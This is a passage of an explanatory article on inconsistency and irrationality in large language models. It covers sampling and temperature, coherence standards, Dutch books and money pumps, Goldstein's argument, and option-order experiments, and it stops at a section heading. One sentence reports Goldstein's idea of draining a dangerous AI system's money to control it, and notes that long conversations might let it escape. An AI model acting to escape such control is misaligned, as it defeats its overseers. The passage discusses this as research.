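# Irrational and Inconsistent Answers from Large Language Models, and Attempts to Make Them More Rational

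## How a language model produces an answer, and what makes answers inconsistent or irrational

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are often sensible, but not always consistent with each other. A model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. It may abandon a correct answer because the user objected. It may give probabilities for rain and no rain tomorrow that add up to 115%.

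Two answers are inconsistent when they differ even though nothing relevant to the question has changed, or when they cannot both be true. "Irrational" is a vaguer word. It means departing from some standard of logic, probability or choice, and it is of little use until someone names the standard. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some of the definitions in use contradict one another. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found similar disagreement about "rational". Economists use it to mean maximising expected utility with consistent preferences, philosophers tend to ask whether a belief or action is justified, and psychologists still disagree among themselves about the definition.

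### From prompt to text

The text a user sends is the prompt. The model works on it in tokens, and a token, as Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains, can be a word, part of a word or a single character. From the tokens so far the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These are the token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words:

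| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 0 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 0 | .23 |

The next step is to choose a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". Sampling, the usual method, draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33% of the time. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the answer ends.

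An early sampled word therefore affects the rest of the answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of .6 and "No" .4 as the first word of its answer. Greedy decoding always produces "Yes", but sampling produces "No" four times in ten. The sentences that follow will then tend to give reasons for "No", because the model is continuing a text that contains that word.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the draw. The program divides each score u by the temperature T before converting it, so that the probability of token i is

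p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.5 the gap between the scores of "all" and "that" doubles, from 1.7 to 3.4, and "all" takes a larger share. At 10 the gaps nearly vanish and the four words come out almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The order of the words never changes, though. Lowering the temperature makes a model's favourite next token come up more often, and if that token begins a wrong answer, the wrong answer will come up more often too.

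Greedy decoding should give the same text each time if the model and prompt stay the same, but in practice some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and attributed the remaining differences to hardware and server load. Computers round off long decimals, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition, and that order can change with the number of other requests on the same server. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Users of many newer models cannot control the temperature. The reasoning models in that study had no temperature setting for users, and according to the documentation of OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores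 the setting.

### Context, training and written-out reasoning

A model's context is everything it takes as input when it computes the next token. This includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company silently places before the user's text. An exercise for students at Calvin University displays a conversation in this form, as one document made of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context, not the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

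Separate conversations therefore share no memory, unless the company has added a feature that copies notes from old conversations into new ones. A chatbot that contradicts yesterday's answer may have produced today's without access to it, whereas a person who contradicts yesterday's opinion has forgotten it or changed their mind. This explanation doesn't apply to a contradiction within one conversation, because the earlier answer is part of the context.

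Developers set a model's weights by training it in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. In fine-tuning, which has a narrower goal, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and later reward it for the kind of response that people marked as the better of two. None of these stages, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them, includes checking the model's answer to one question against its answer to another.

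Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as those that learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A model generates the chain's tokens the same way as any others, so two runs on the same question can produce different reasoning and different answers.

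Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi see a tension between how developers train models and how people judge them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, but people read its output as they would human speech and look for truth and coherence. A model can therefore be excellent at prediction and still look irrational. Fine-tuning adds other goals, but the standard for rationality still has to come from outside the training, and critics should say which standard they are using.

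### Four standards

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, list four requirements for any rational agent. Its decisions should rest on facts, its conclusions should not contradict one another, irrelevant context should not affect its decisions, and it should be able to rank its options. A slightly different division fits the experiments better, because the requirement about facts concerns correctness more than consistency, and the list has no separate item for probability, which many experiments test.

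Invariance means giving the same answer when only irrelevant features of the question change, such as the order of the options or the choice of words. A model breaks it if it behaves like this on the capital of Australia:

- With the options in the order Canberra, Sydney, it picks Canberra.
- With the options in the order Sydney, Canberra, it picks Sydney.

Logical coherence forbids asserting both a statement and its denial. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, illustrate a breach with a double negation:

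- Is it true that cats are mammals? Yes.
- Is it false that cats are not mammals? No.

A contradiction can also involve three answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three together are not, so a test that checks answers one at a time, or even in pairs, can miss the contradiction.

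Probabilistic coherence asks that stated chances obey the rules of probability. The simplest rule is that the chance of an event and the chance of its not happening sum to one:

- Chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow: 70%.
- Chance of no rain in Oslo tomorrow: 45%.

Either figure might be a fair forecast on its own, but giving both leaves the forecaster open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever the weather does. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answers. They are easy to confuse with token probabilities, which always sum to one because of how the model converts scores into probabilities. That conversion doesn't ensure that the "70%" in one reply agrees with the "45%" in another.

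Coherent preference rules out circles:

- Tea over coffee, and coffee over juice.
- Juice over tea.

A chooser like this can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the chooser worse off. The standard doesn't specify whether tea is better than juice.

The borders between the four are partly a matter of convention. For example, Jiang and colleagues count equal treatment of equivalent wordings as logical consistency, while others would call it invariance.

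### Human-like bias

Researchers also ask whether models repeat common errors of human judgment. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read a description of a politically engaged woman named Linda, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

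This bias breaks probabilistic coherence. A framing effect, where two descriptions of the same choice lead to different decisions, breaks invariance. Other human tendencies need not break any of the four standards. Someone who always prefers a small sum today to a much larger one next year is impatient, but may be consistent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats cognitive biases separately from failures of rationality. It cites studies that illustrate this difference, in which language models discounted future rewards more steeply than people do, yet chose more consistently than people in tasks that resemble gambling. A model can also break invariance without copying any well-known human mistake, for example when its answer depends on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers.

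Researchers have also long disagreed about whether human biases are irrational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe one camp in psychology that considers mental shortcuts reasonable for a mind with limited time and knowledge. So evidence that a model resembles people on some task is not enough to show that the model is irrational.

### Consistency is not correctness

A model's answers can be consistent and still be false. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, in every wording and with the options in every order, its answers satisfy invariance. If it also answers "no" when asked whether Canberra is the capital, its answers are logically coherent as well.

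Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question, using nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They took a model's greedy answer to a science or trivia question, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and picked out the cases where the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but they made repeated errors about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not carry over to current ones. Even if it doesn't, a method that looks for mistakes by checking whether a model agrees with itself cannot find a mistake that the model always repeats. The one such method that Tan and colleagues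 tested did about as well as guessing on these errors, or worse.

Consistency scores differ in whether they depend on correctness. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by taking the share p of runs on which a system succeeds at a task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. A system that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, as does one that fails on all five, while a system that succeeds on four scores 0.36. Gu and Chen count a group of five linked questions as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly, so a model that stuck coherently to a false belief would fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the groups. Both measures are reasonable, but a "consistency" of 60% means different things under each.

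If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different answers, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer, but a model that gives the same answer each time may still be wrong.

### Random variation and systematic sensitivity

Suppose two models are asked whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answers "Canberra" on 70% of runs, whatever the order of the options. The other always picks the city listed first. If each model is run only once with each order, both could easily give the same answers.

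The two models need different treatment. If the first model answers 15 times and the user keeps the most common answer, that answer will be Canberra about 95% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. Neither this procedure nor a lower temperature helps with the second model, which gives the same answer all 15 times. Reversing the order of the options reveals the fault, but averaging over both orders only gives a tie, so the user knows the answer is unreliable but still can't tell which city is the capital.

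Current models fail some questions every time and others only some of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models easy questions in groups of four close variants and ran every question six times. The strictest score required a model to succeed on repeated runs of all four variants. Averaged over the models, roughly half of the shortfall on that score came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it passed on some runs and failed on others. More attempts might help with the questions a model sometimes passed, but would not help with those it always failed.

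Hägele and colleagues make a related distinction with the formula error = bias² + variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to choose one particular wrong option, and variance is scatter among the options. They compute the share of total error that comes from variance, which runs from 0, where the model errs in the same way every time, to 1, where its errors follow no pattern. A better model can make fewer errors and still have a higher share of error from variance. In their multiple-choice tests, however, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from one sample to the next, so any effect of that change on the answers would count as variance, even if it was perfectly regular.

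The same caution applies to choices. Reusens and colleagues borrow an idea from economics, that the value behind a choice has a systematic part and a random part. A chooser with almost no preference between tea and juice will occasionally produce a circle of preferences by chance. A single circle is therefore weak evidence of systematic inconsistency, but it becomes strong evidence if it recurs on most of twenty runs.

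### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theoretical argument can establish what training does or does not guarantee under stated assumptions, but not how often a given model goes wrong. To measure that, researchers change one feature of a question and keep everything else fixed. For example, they reorder the answer options and measure the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model then chooses a different option. Such an experiment can identify a cause if researchers also repeat the unchanged question to see how much the answers vary anyway.

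Tests of logically linked answers can prove that a model has made an error even when nobody knows the truth, as with forecasts, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Choice experiments can reveal whether a model's decisions fit any stable ranking and whether they resemble human decisions. But the classic tasks are famous, and a model's training text may contain the Linda problem many times. Observing chatbots in ordinary use comes closest to what people experience, but the wording, the system prompt and the model may all change at once, so causes are hard to separate.

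Researchers test a remedy by comparing a model's answers with and without a change to the prompt, the number of answers sampled, the training or the network. These trials can show that the remedy works on the questions they include. They need to report accuracy as well as consistency, because a model that answered "A" to every question would be perfectly consistent, however many it got wrong.

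## Theoretical arguments about whether a next-word predictor can be coherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a system that answers by predicting the next word will give conflicting probabilities and make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, however much computing power goes into training it. The argument relies on two older ideas, the Dutch book and the money pump.

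### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose the forecaster who puts the chance of rain in Oslo at 70% and the chance of no rain at 45% will buy or sell bets at those prices. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains costs $70, and one that pays $100 if it stays dry costs $45. A bookmaker sells the forecaster both for $115. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses $15 whatever the weather. If the two figures added up to 85%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the forecaster for $85, and the forecaster would again lose $15. The philosopher Rabinowicz points out that the bookmaker in such arguments knows no more than the bettor does.

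The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the stated probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. In this version of the theorem, roughly as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives it, probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

It is easy to prove that coherent forecasts rule out a Dutch book. If the stated probabilities all come from a single distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no bet can win in every outcome. The proof that every incoherent forecast allows a Dutch book treats each forecast as a point in space. The coherent forecasts form a region without dents, so a flat surface can separate any incoherent forecast from them, and the tilt of that surface gives the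 stakes for the Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a forecast is. Their arbitrage profit is

max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes of Σ b(i) × (x(i) − p(i)) ], with Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1,

where p(i) is the stated probability of event i, and x(i) is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the Oslo forecaster the answer is 0.075, or $15 on tickets with a total face value of $200. The same number measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, here 62.5% and 37.5%, which moves each figure by 7.5 points. Accuracy doesn't enter into it: in Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% also scores zero.

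### Money pumps

A similar test applies to preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and starts with tea. They swap the tea for juice, and then the juice for coffee. A trader then offers the tea back for a small fee, and they pay it because they prefer tea to coffee. They now have the tea they started with but less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps like this one to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice.

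Critics reply that a sensible person would foresee the last trade, or would make a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that other money pumps work even on people who look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems. A model offered each trade in a new conversation can use neither defence, since it has no record of earlier trades and no information about later ones.

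Incoherence is less closely linked to exploitation for preferences than for probabilities, where exploitation is part of what de Finetti's theorem states. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there are no coherence theorems*, points out that the classic theorem about expected utility doesn't mention exploitation. It shows which preferences fit the theory. Showing that a chooser with other preferences can be exploited requires a separate argument, with its own assumptions about how the chooser trades.

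### Goldstein's argument step by step

Goldstein assumes, in the model's favour, that an ideally rational model's token probabilities should be semantically coherent, meaning that they follow from the probabilities it assigns to the propositions the words express. The probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" must then equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?". Rationality requires this coherence because reasoning that ignores what sentences mean will not reliably lead from true statements to other true statements. Real models have broken this rule. Goldstein cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?".

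Now suppose three candidates are standing in an election. A is the proposition that the first will win, and B that the second will. In separate conversations, the model gives "yes" a probability of .4 for A, .4 for B and .8 for "A or B". These probabilities are semantically coherent because A and B cannot both be true, so the probability of "A or B" should be the sum of the other two. Greedy decoding picks the likelier word each time, so the model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which cannot all be true.

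Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational. Some hold that people should assert only what they know, which rules out asserting all three. Others think it is fine to offer a best guess on each question separately, and a person who did so would give the same answers as the model. Goldstein therefore treats the case as an introductory example and moves on to questions about how likely A and B are.

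Suppose the model's token probabilities reflect three hypotheses about the election, each of them coherent:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | .4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | .3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | .3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When the model is asked how likely A is, "30%" has a probability of .4, and "10%" and "20%" have .3 each, so greedy decoding outputs "30%". For B it outputs "40%", again from hypothesis 1. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give "30%" for "A or B", so that answer has a probability of .6, against .4 for hypothesis 1's answer, and greedy decoding outputs it. The model's answers therefore put "A or B" at 30%, lower than the 40% for B alone.

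Goldstein says a person torn between the same three hypotheses would instead average their forecasts. For A this gives .4 × 30% + .3 × 10% + .3 × 20% = 21%, and the same sum gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". These figures are coherent because an average of coherent forecasts is always coherent. Sampling doesn't make the model coherent either. If it draws each of the three answers at random from the probabilities above, they add up correctly only about 17% of the time.

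Goldstein turns the answers into actions by having the model play a casino game in which it names the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if it wins. With the same token probabilities, the model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells one on "A or B" for $30. If A or B comes true, the model collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the ticket it sold, and if neither does, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 either way.

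Choices can go wrong in the same manner. Let the token probabilities reflect four rankings of three options:

- A, then B, then C: .4
- B, then C, then A: .2
- C, then A, then B: .2
- C, then B, then A: .2

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, turns these leanings into fixed circular preferences. The model can then be used as a money pump, since a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap around the circle until it holds the option it started with and has less money. The same pattern occurs in Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking produce circular majorities.

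Goldstein argues that choosing the action with the highest expected value and choosing the most likely description of an action are different tasks, so a system can be good at the second without being good at the first.

### Are the probabilities spread out enough?

With greedy decoding, the argument works only if the most likely hypothesis has less than half of the total weight. If hypothesis 1 had a weight of .6, the model would follow it on every question and answer 30%, 40% and 70%. Other hypotheses with more combined weight than the most likely one must also agree on an answer, as they do on "A or B". Goldstein often uses the word "guaranteed", but it applies only under these conditions.

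Goldstein expects them to hold because people write very different things about likelihoods, and a good predictor of text has to spread probability across them. Training also penalises extreme predictions. But Goldstein grants that a model could in principle be certain of its likelihood claims, for instance by averaging the hypotheses in an earlier layer of the network and then giving "21%" a probability of one. Such a model would still be a next-word predictor, so the obstacle comes from training rather than from next-word prediction itself. Goldstein calls fine-tuning irrelevant to the argument, yet the case for spread-out probabilities rests on what best predicts the training text, and fine-tuning by reward has a different target. A commenter made a similar point about the online essay *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, which describes a model's rationality as an incidental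 product of imitating text. The commenter replied that this holds only for models pretrained on text, and contrasted them with models built mainly through training by reward.

Andrews and Sarkar's experiment is also relevant to this assumption. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, questions about stock returns five times each at a temperature of one, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of them. If the most likely answer to a question had a probability below one half, all five answers would match at most about 6% of the time. The model's forecasts were still open to a Dutch book.

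This suggests a cause other than Goldstein's. If token probabilities are semantically coherent and nearly all the weight is on one answer to each question, the answers should be coherent or close to it. In Goldstein's example, averaging many sampled answers would remove the incoherence by bringing the model near 21%, 25% and 46%. But averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B reduced its incoherence only modestly, most likely because its probabilities were not semantically coherent. Although this was an older model tested on one kind of question, the result shows that a model can be incoherent without being uncertain between hypotheses.

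For choices, Goldstein's picture may be closer to the truth. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether circular choices are better explained by random noise around a single ranking or by a mixture of several rankings. Noise around a single ranking could not explain the circular choices in any of the models and datasets the paper covers.

Goldstein also considers a model designed to give up semantic coherence. It could answer no to A and no to B, and then give "yes" zero probability as an answer to "A or B", so that all three answers agree. This would make its predictions worse, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" as well, and the training text will contain plenty of both. Goldstein leaves open whether any such procedure could work across a whole language.

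### Coherence within one conversation

All of these examples put each question in a new conversation. If the conversation already contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a good predictor of text will continue with 70% for "A or B". Goldstein accepts this, and suggests that each conversation might have its own agent even if the underlying model has none. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen linked questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one message, the incoherence shrank to about what rounding would produce.

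The model's answers can still depend on which question comes first. In the election example, if the conversation begins with A, the model answers 30%, which only hypothesis 1 supports, and then gives 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If the conversation begins with "A or B", the model answers 30%, which rules out hypothesis 1. Each conversation is coherent on its own, but a bookmaker could sell the model a ticket on "A or B" for $70 in the first and buy it back for $30 in the second.

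Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that even a perfect predictor of text can give inconsistent answers. For example, suppose a body of text has two authors who each wrote half of it. One asserts a claim and writes informally 70% of the time, and the other denies it and writes formally 70% of the time. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a 70% chance when the question is informal and 30% when it is formal. If these chances set the price of a ticket that pays $100 when the claim is true, a trader can buy the ticket for $30 using the formal question and sell it for $70 using the informal one, making $40 whether or not the claim is true.

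Dragonevskiy grants that the predictor is rational about its training text, where style is evidence about who is writing. But a user who happens to type informally has given no evidence about the claim. Dragonevskiy blames the training objective, which never compares the same claim across two contexts, and concludes that more data or a larger model won't fix the problem.

How serious incoherence is depends on what should be coherent. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) raises the question of whether "an LLM" means the underlying model or one of its many running instances. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That seems reasonable for a model playing characters in a story, but less so when two people ask the same assistant the same factual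 question on the same day, since they don't care which instance answers.

Goldstein suggests that people might exploit this weakness to control a dangerous AI system, through a series of trades that drains its money. This works only if the system encounters each trade separately, and Goldstein notes that long conversations could let it escape.

### Coherence inside the network

Another reply is that the answers are the wrong place to look. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence, its strength of belief in a proposition p, from the token probabilities that follow the question "Is it the case that p?". In its simplest version the definition is

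credence(p) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Dividing by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities excludes replies that avoid the question. If "yes" has a probability of .6 and "no" has .2, the credence is .6/.8, or .75. In Goldstein's first example, the credences are .4 for A, .4 for B and .8 for "A or B". These are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the model has to output a single word.

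Goldstein replies that a state must function as a belief to count as one. In people, beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others. A language model produces an output because its token probabilities make that output likely, and desire plays no part. Goldstein admits that a network could in principle contain beliefs and desires that together steer the token probabilities. But its bets in the casino would still lose money, and on many theories a system that acts so incoherently does not have beliefs.

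Disorder is a matter of degree, though. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a more recent definition by Goldstein and Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it has them and is rational. People have some circular preferences too, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs. To settle the question for models, researchers would have to count how often they are incoherent.

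### Models that reason first or use a calculator

Goldstein does not discuss models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose such a model lists the three hypotheses about the election with their weights and begins to average them. When it reaches the answer, its context contains the sum .4 × 30% + .3 × 10% + .3 × 20%, and "21%" is much more likely than any other continuation. The next-word predictor has then done what Goldstein's rational person does. Using a calculator would make the arithmetic more reliable.

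But neither ensures that separate conversations start from the same weights. Suppose the model uses weights of .4, .3 and .3 when the questions are about A and B, but .5, .25 and .25 when the question is about "A or B". Its answers are then 21%, 25% and 50%. A Dutch book is still possible, though the sure loss falls from $40 to $4. So written reasoning can greatly reduce the incoherence without ruling it out. This fits the research that Andrews cites, in which models that reasoned at greater length obeyed the axioms of choice better, but forecasts broke the rules of probability substantially even with extended reasoning.

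### Negation

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) reach a conclusion like Goldstein's without assuming semantic coherence. They start from the probabilities that a model gives to whole strings of text. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation must sum to one. But the strings "it is raining" and "it is not raining" share the total with every other string the model might produce, so their probabilities sum to less than one. Every logical truth should likewise have a probability of one, but a distribution over strings can give that probability to only one string. Asher and Bhar conclude that models that choose their output from such a distribution must make logical errors, and that the risk of error grows with the length of a chain of reasoning.

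The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about errors doesn't follow so easily. A string can be improbable because there are many other ways to say the same thing, and its probability is then weak evidence of whether the model treats it as true. Any particular ten-step proof, for example, may have a tiny probability because there are thousands of correct ways to write it. Hofweber and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by comparing only "yes" with "no". Asher and Bhar prove that string probabilities are not degrees of belief. Experiments are needed to show whether a model mishandles "not" in its answers, and theirs used small models that are now old. RoBERTa-large, for example, gave the same completion to a sentence and to its negation in 32 of 51 cases, including the claim that a teacher is "not most likely teaching at a school".

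### What a proof can settle without data

Arguments like these can show that certain properties are incompatible. If Goldstein is right, no model can combine semantically coherent token probabilities, sufficient uncertainty between hypotheses, and coherent answers across separate conversations. This would be true even of models that nobody has built yet, which no experiment could establish. A model that does give coherent answers would have to lack at least one of the other two properties, and researchers could check which.

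Such an argument can't establish how often a model contradicts itself, or by how much. Goldstein says the frequency of incoherent action is hard to predict, because it depends on how uncertain models are and on whether the rankings they mix mostly agree. A Dutch book doesn't measure the size of the problem either, since a bookmaker can make any sure profit as large as they like by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats it as a yes-or-no test. The paper also tests something close to Goldstein's starting assumption, by checking whether a model's probabilities belong to events or only to particular descriptions of them.

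### Do rational norms apply to language models?

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because norms of rationality apply to people. Things these norms do not apply to, such as toasters, cannot violate them, and Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational. Before calling a language model irrational, one should therefore ask whether the norms apply to it.

For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model should be coherent depends on its training. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and a false belief is defective for that reason alone. A model that has only been pretrained is supposed to match its training text, and text on the internet constantly contradicts itself. If such a model gives both a claim and its denial more than a 50% chance, it may be working as intended. Fine-tuning can add a new aim. When developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states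 acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms then apply to the model as they do to people.

They support the last step with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. One can score a forecast by adding up the squared gaps between its probabilities and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower is better. Joyce proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. In the election example, the averaged forecast is one of these:

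| Outcome | Score of 30%, 40%, 30% | Score of 21%, 25%, 46% |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| B wins | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neither wins | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Anyone who aims at truth therefore has a reason to avoid incoherence, even if they never place a bet.

The claim about fine-tuning is the weakest part of the argument. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false, and developers also reward answers for being helpful or concise. These goals may conflict. When a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent or may have accurately copied incoherent text, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

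According to *How LLMs Might Think*, the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang argue that language models do not think. They hold that anything that thinks must be rational, and that a language model's inferences would be irrational because they would go from beliefs about patterns of words to conclusions about the world. The paper disputes this argument.

People can hold a model's forecasts to the rules of probability because they act on them, even if the model itself isn't the kind of thing that can be irrational. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain and a 45% chance of no rain is a poor guide to whether to carry an umbrella, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

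## Experiments that change the order of options and information

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question says nothing about which one is right. To find out whether it affects a model's answer anyway, researchers ask the same question with the same options in several orders and count how often the chosen option changes. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which they asked what type of energy a radiator gives off:

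| A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

Phi-3-mini chose the letter A in every row, so its answer changed each time. An ordinary test would use only the first row and mark the model correct. The model wasn't ignoring the options completely, though. With "heat" at B, it gave B 44% of the probability it divided among the letters, and A 56%.

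In each row of the table, every option moves one place along, and the last one moves to the front. After four rotations, every option has appeared once at every letter. Trying every order would take 24 runs for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten, so experiments usually use rotations or a random sample of orders.

Two papers from 2023 drew attention to the problem. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reordered the options in several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), and Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* gives the same upper figure. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. Zheng and colleagues found that models favour certain option letters. They attributed this mainly to models giving extra probability to the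 letter tokens themselves, regardless of the text beside them. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Researchers often measure this kind of bias with a single number for how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the option letters. The number is high if a model picks A much more often than D when the right answers are evenly distributed. Ok and colleagues proved that this number is the product of two quantities that can vary separately.

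Suppose a researcher asks a set of questions with K options each, in all K rotations. If the model sticks to one option throughout a question, its K answers land once on each letter. Only questions on which the model changes its answer can make the letters uneven. Let F be the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and let g(r) be the share of the answers to those questions that fall on letter r. The share of all answers that fall on r is then

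f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K, the even share, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

So each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of the typical size of these distances, shrinks by the same factor:

SD(f) = F × SD(g).

SD(g) is the positional skew. It measures how unevenly the answers to flipping questions fall on the letters.

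Consider two invented models that each answer 100 four-option questions in four rotations, giving 400 answers each:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 50 | 10 |
| Answers to the other questions (A, B, C, D) | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Answers to the flipping questions (A, B, C, D) | 80, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| All answers (A, B, C, D) | 130, 90, 90, 90 | 130, 90, 90, 90 |
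| Flip rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.433 |
| Product | 0.043 | 0.043 |

Both models pick A on 32.5% of runs, so they get the same bias rating from the usual score. But Model X changes its answer on half the questions and slightly favors A on those, while Model Y changes its answer on only a tenth and always picks A on those. Among real models, Ok and colleagues found that a large Qwen2.5 model on one benchmark and a small Llama model on another had nearly the same spread from opposite combinations of these two factors, how often the answer changes and how strongly it then favors one option.

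The identity is arithmetic, so it can't explain why a model changes its answer. It holds only if each option appears equally often at each letter, which rotating the options ensures. Both factors can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so neither measures accuracy.

### Which questions flip

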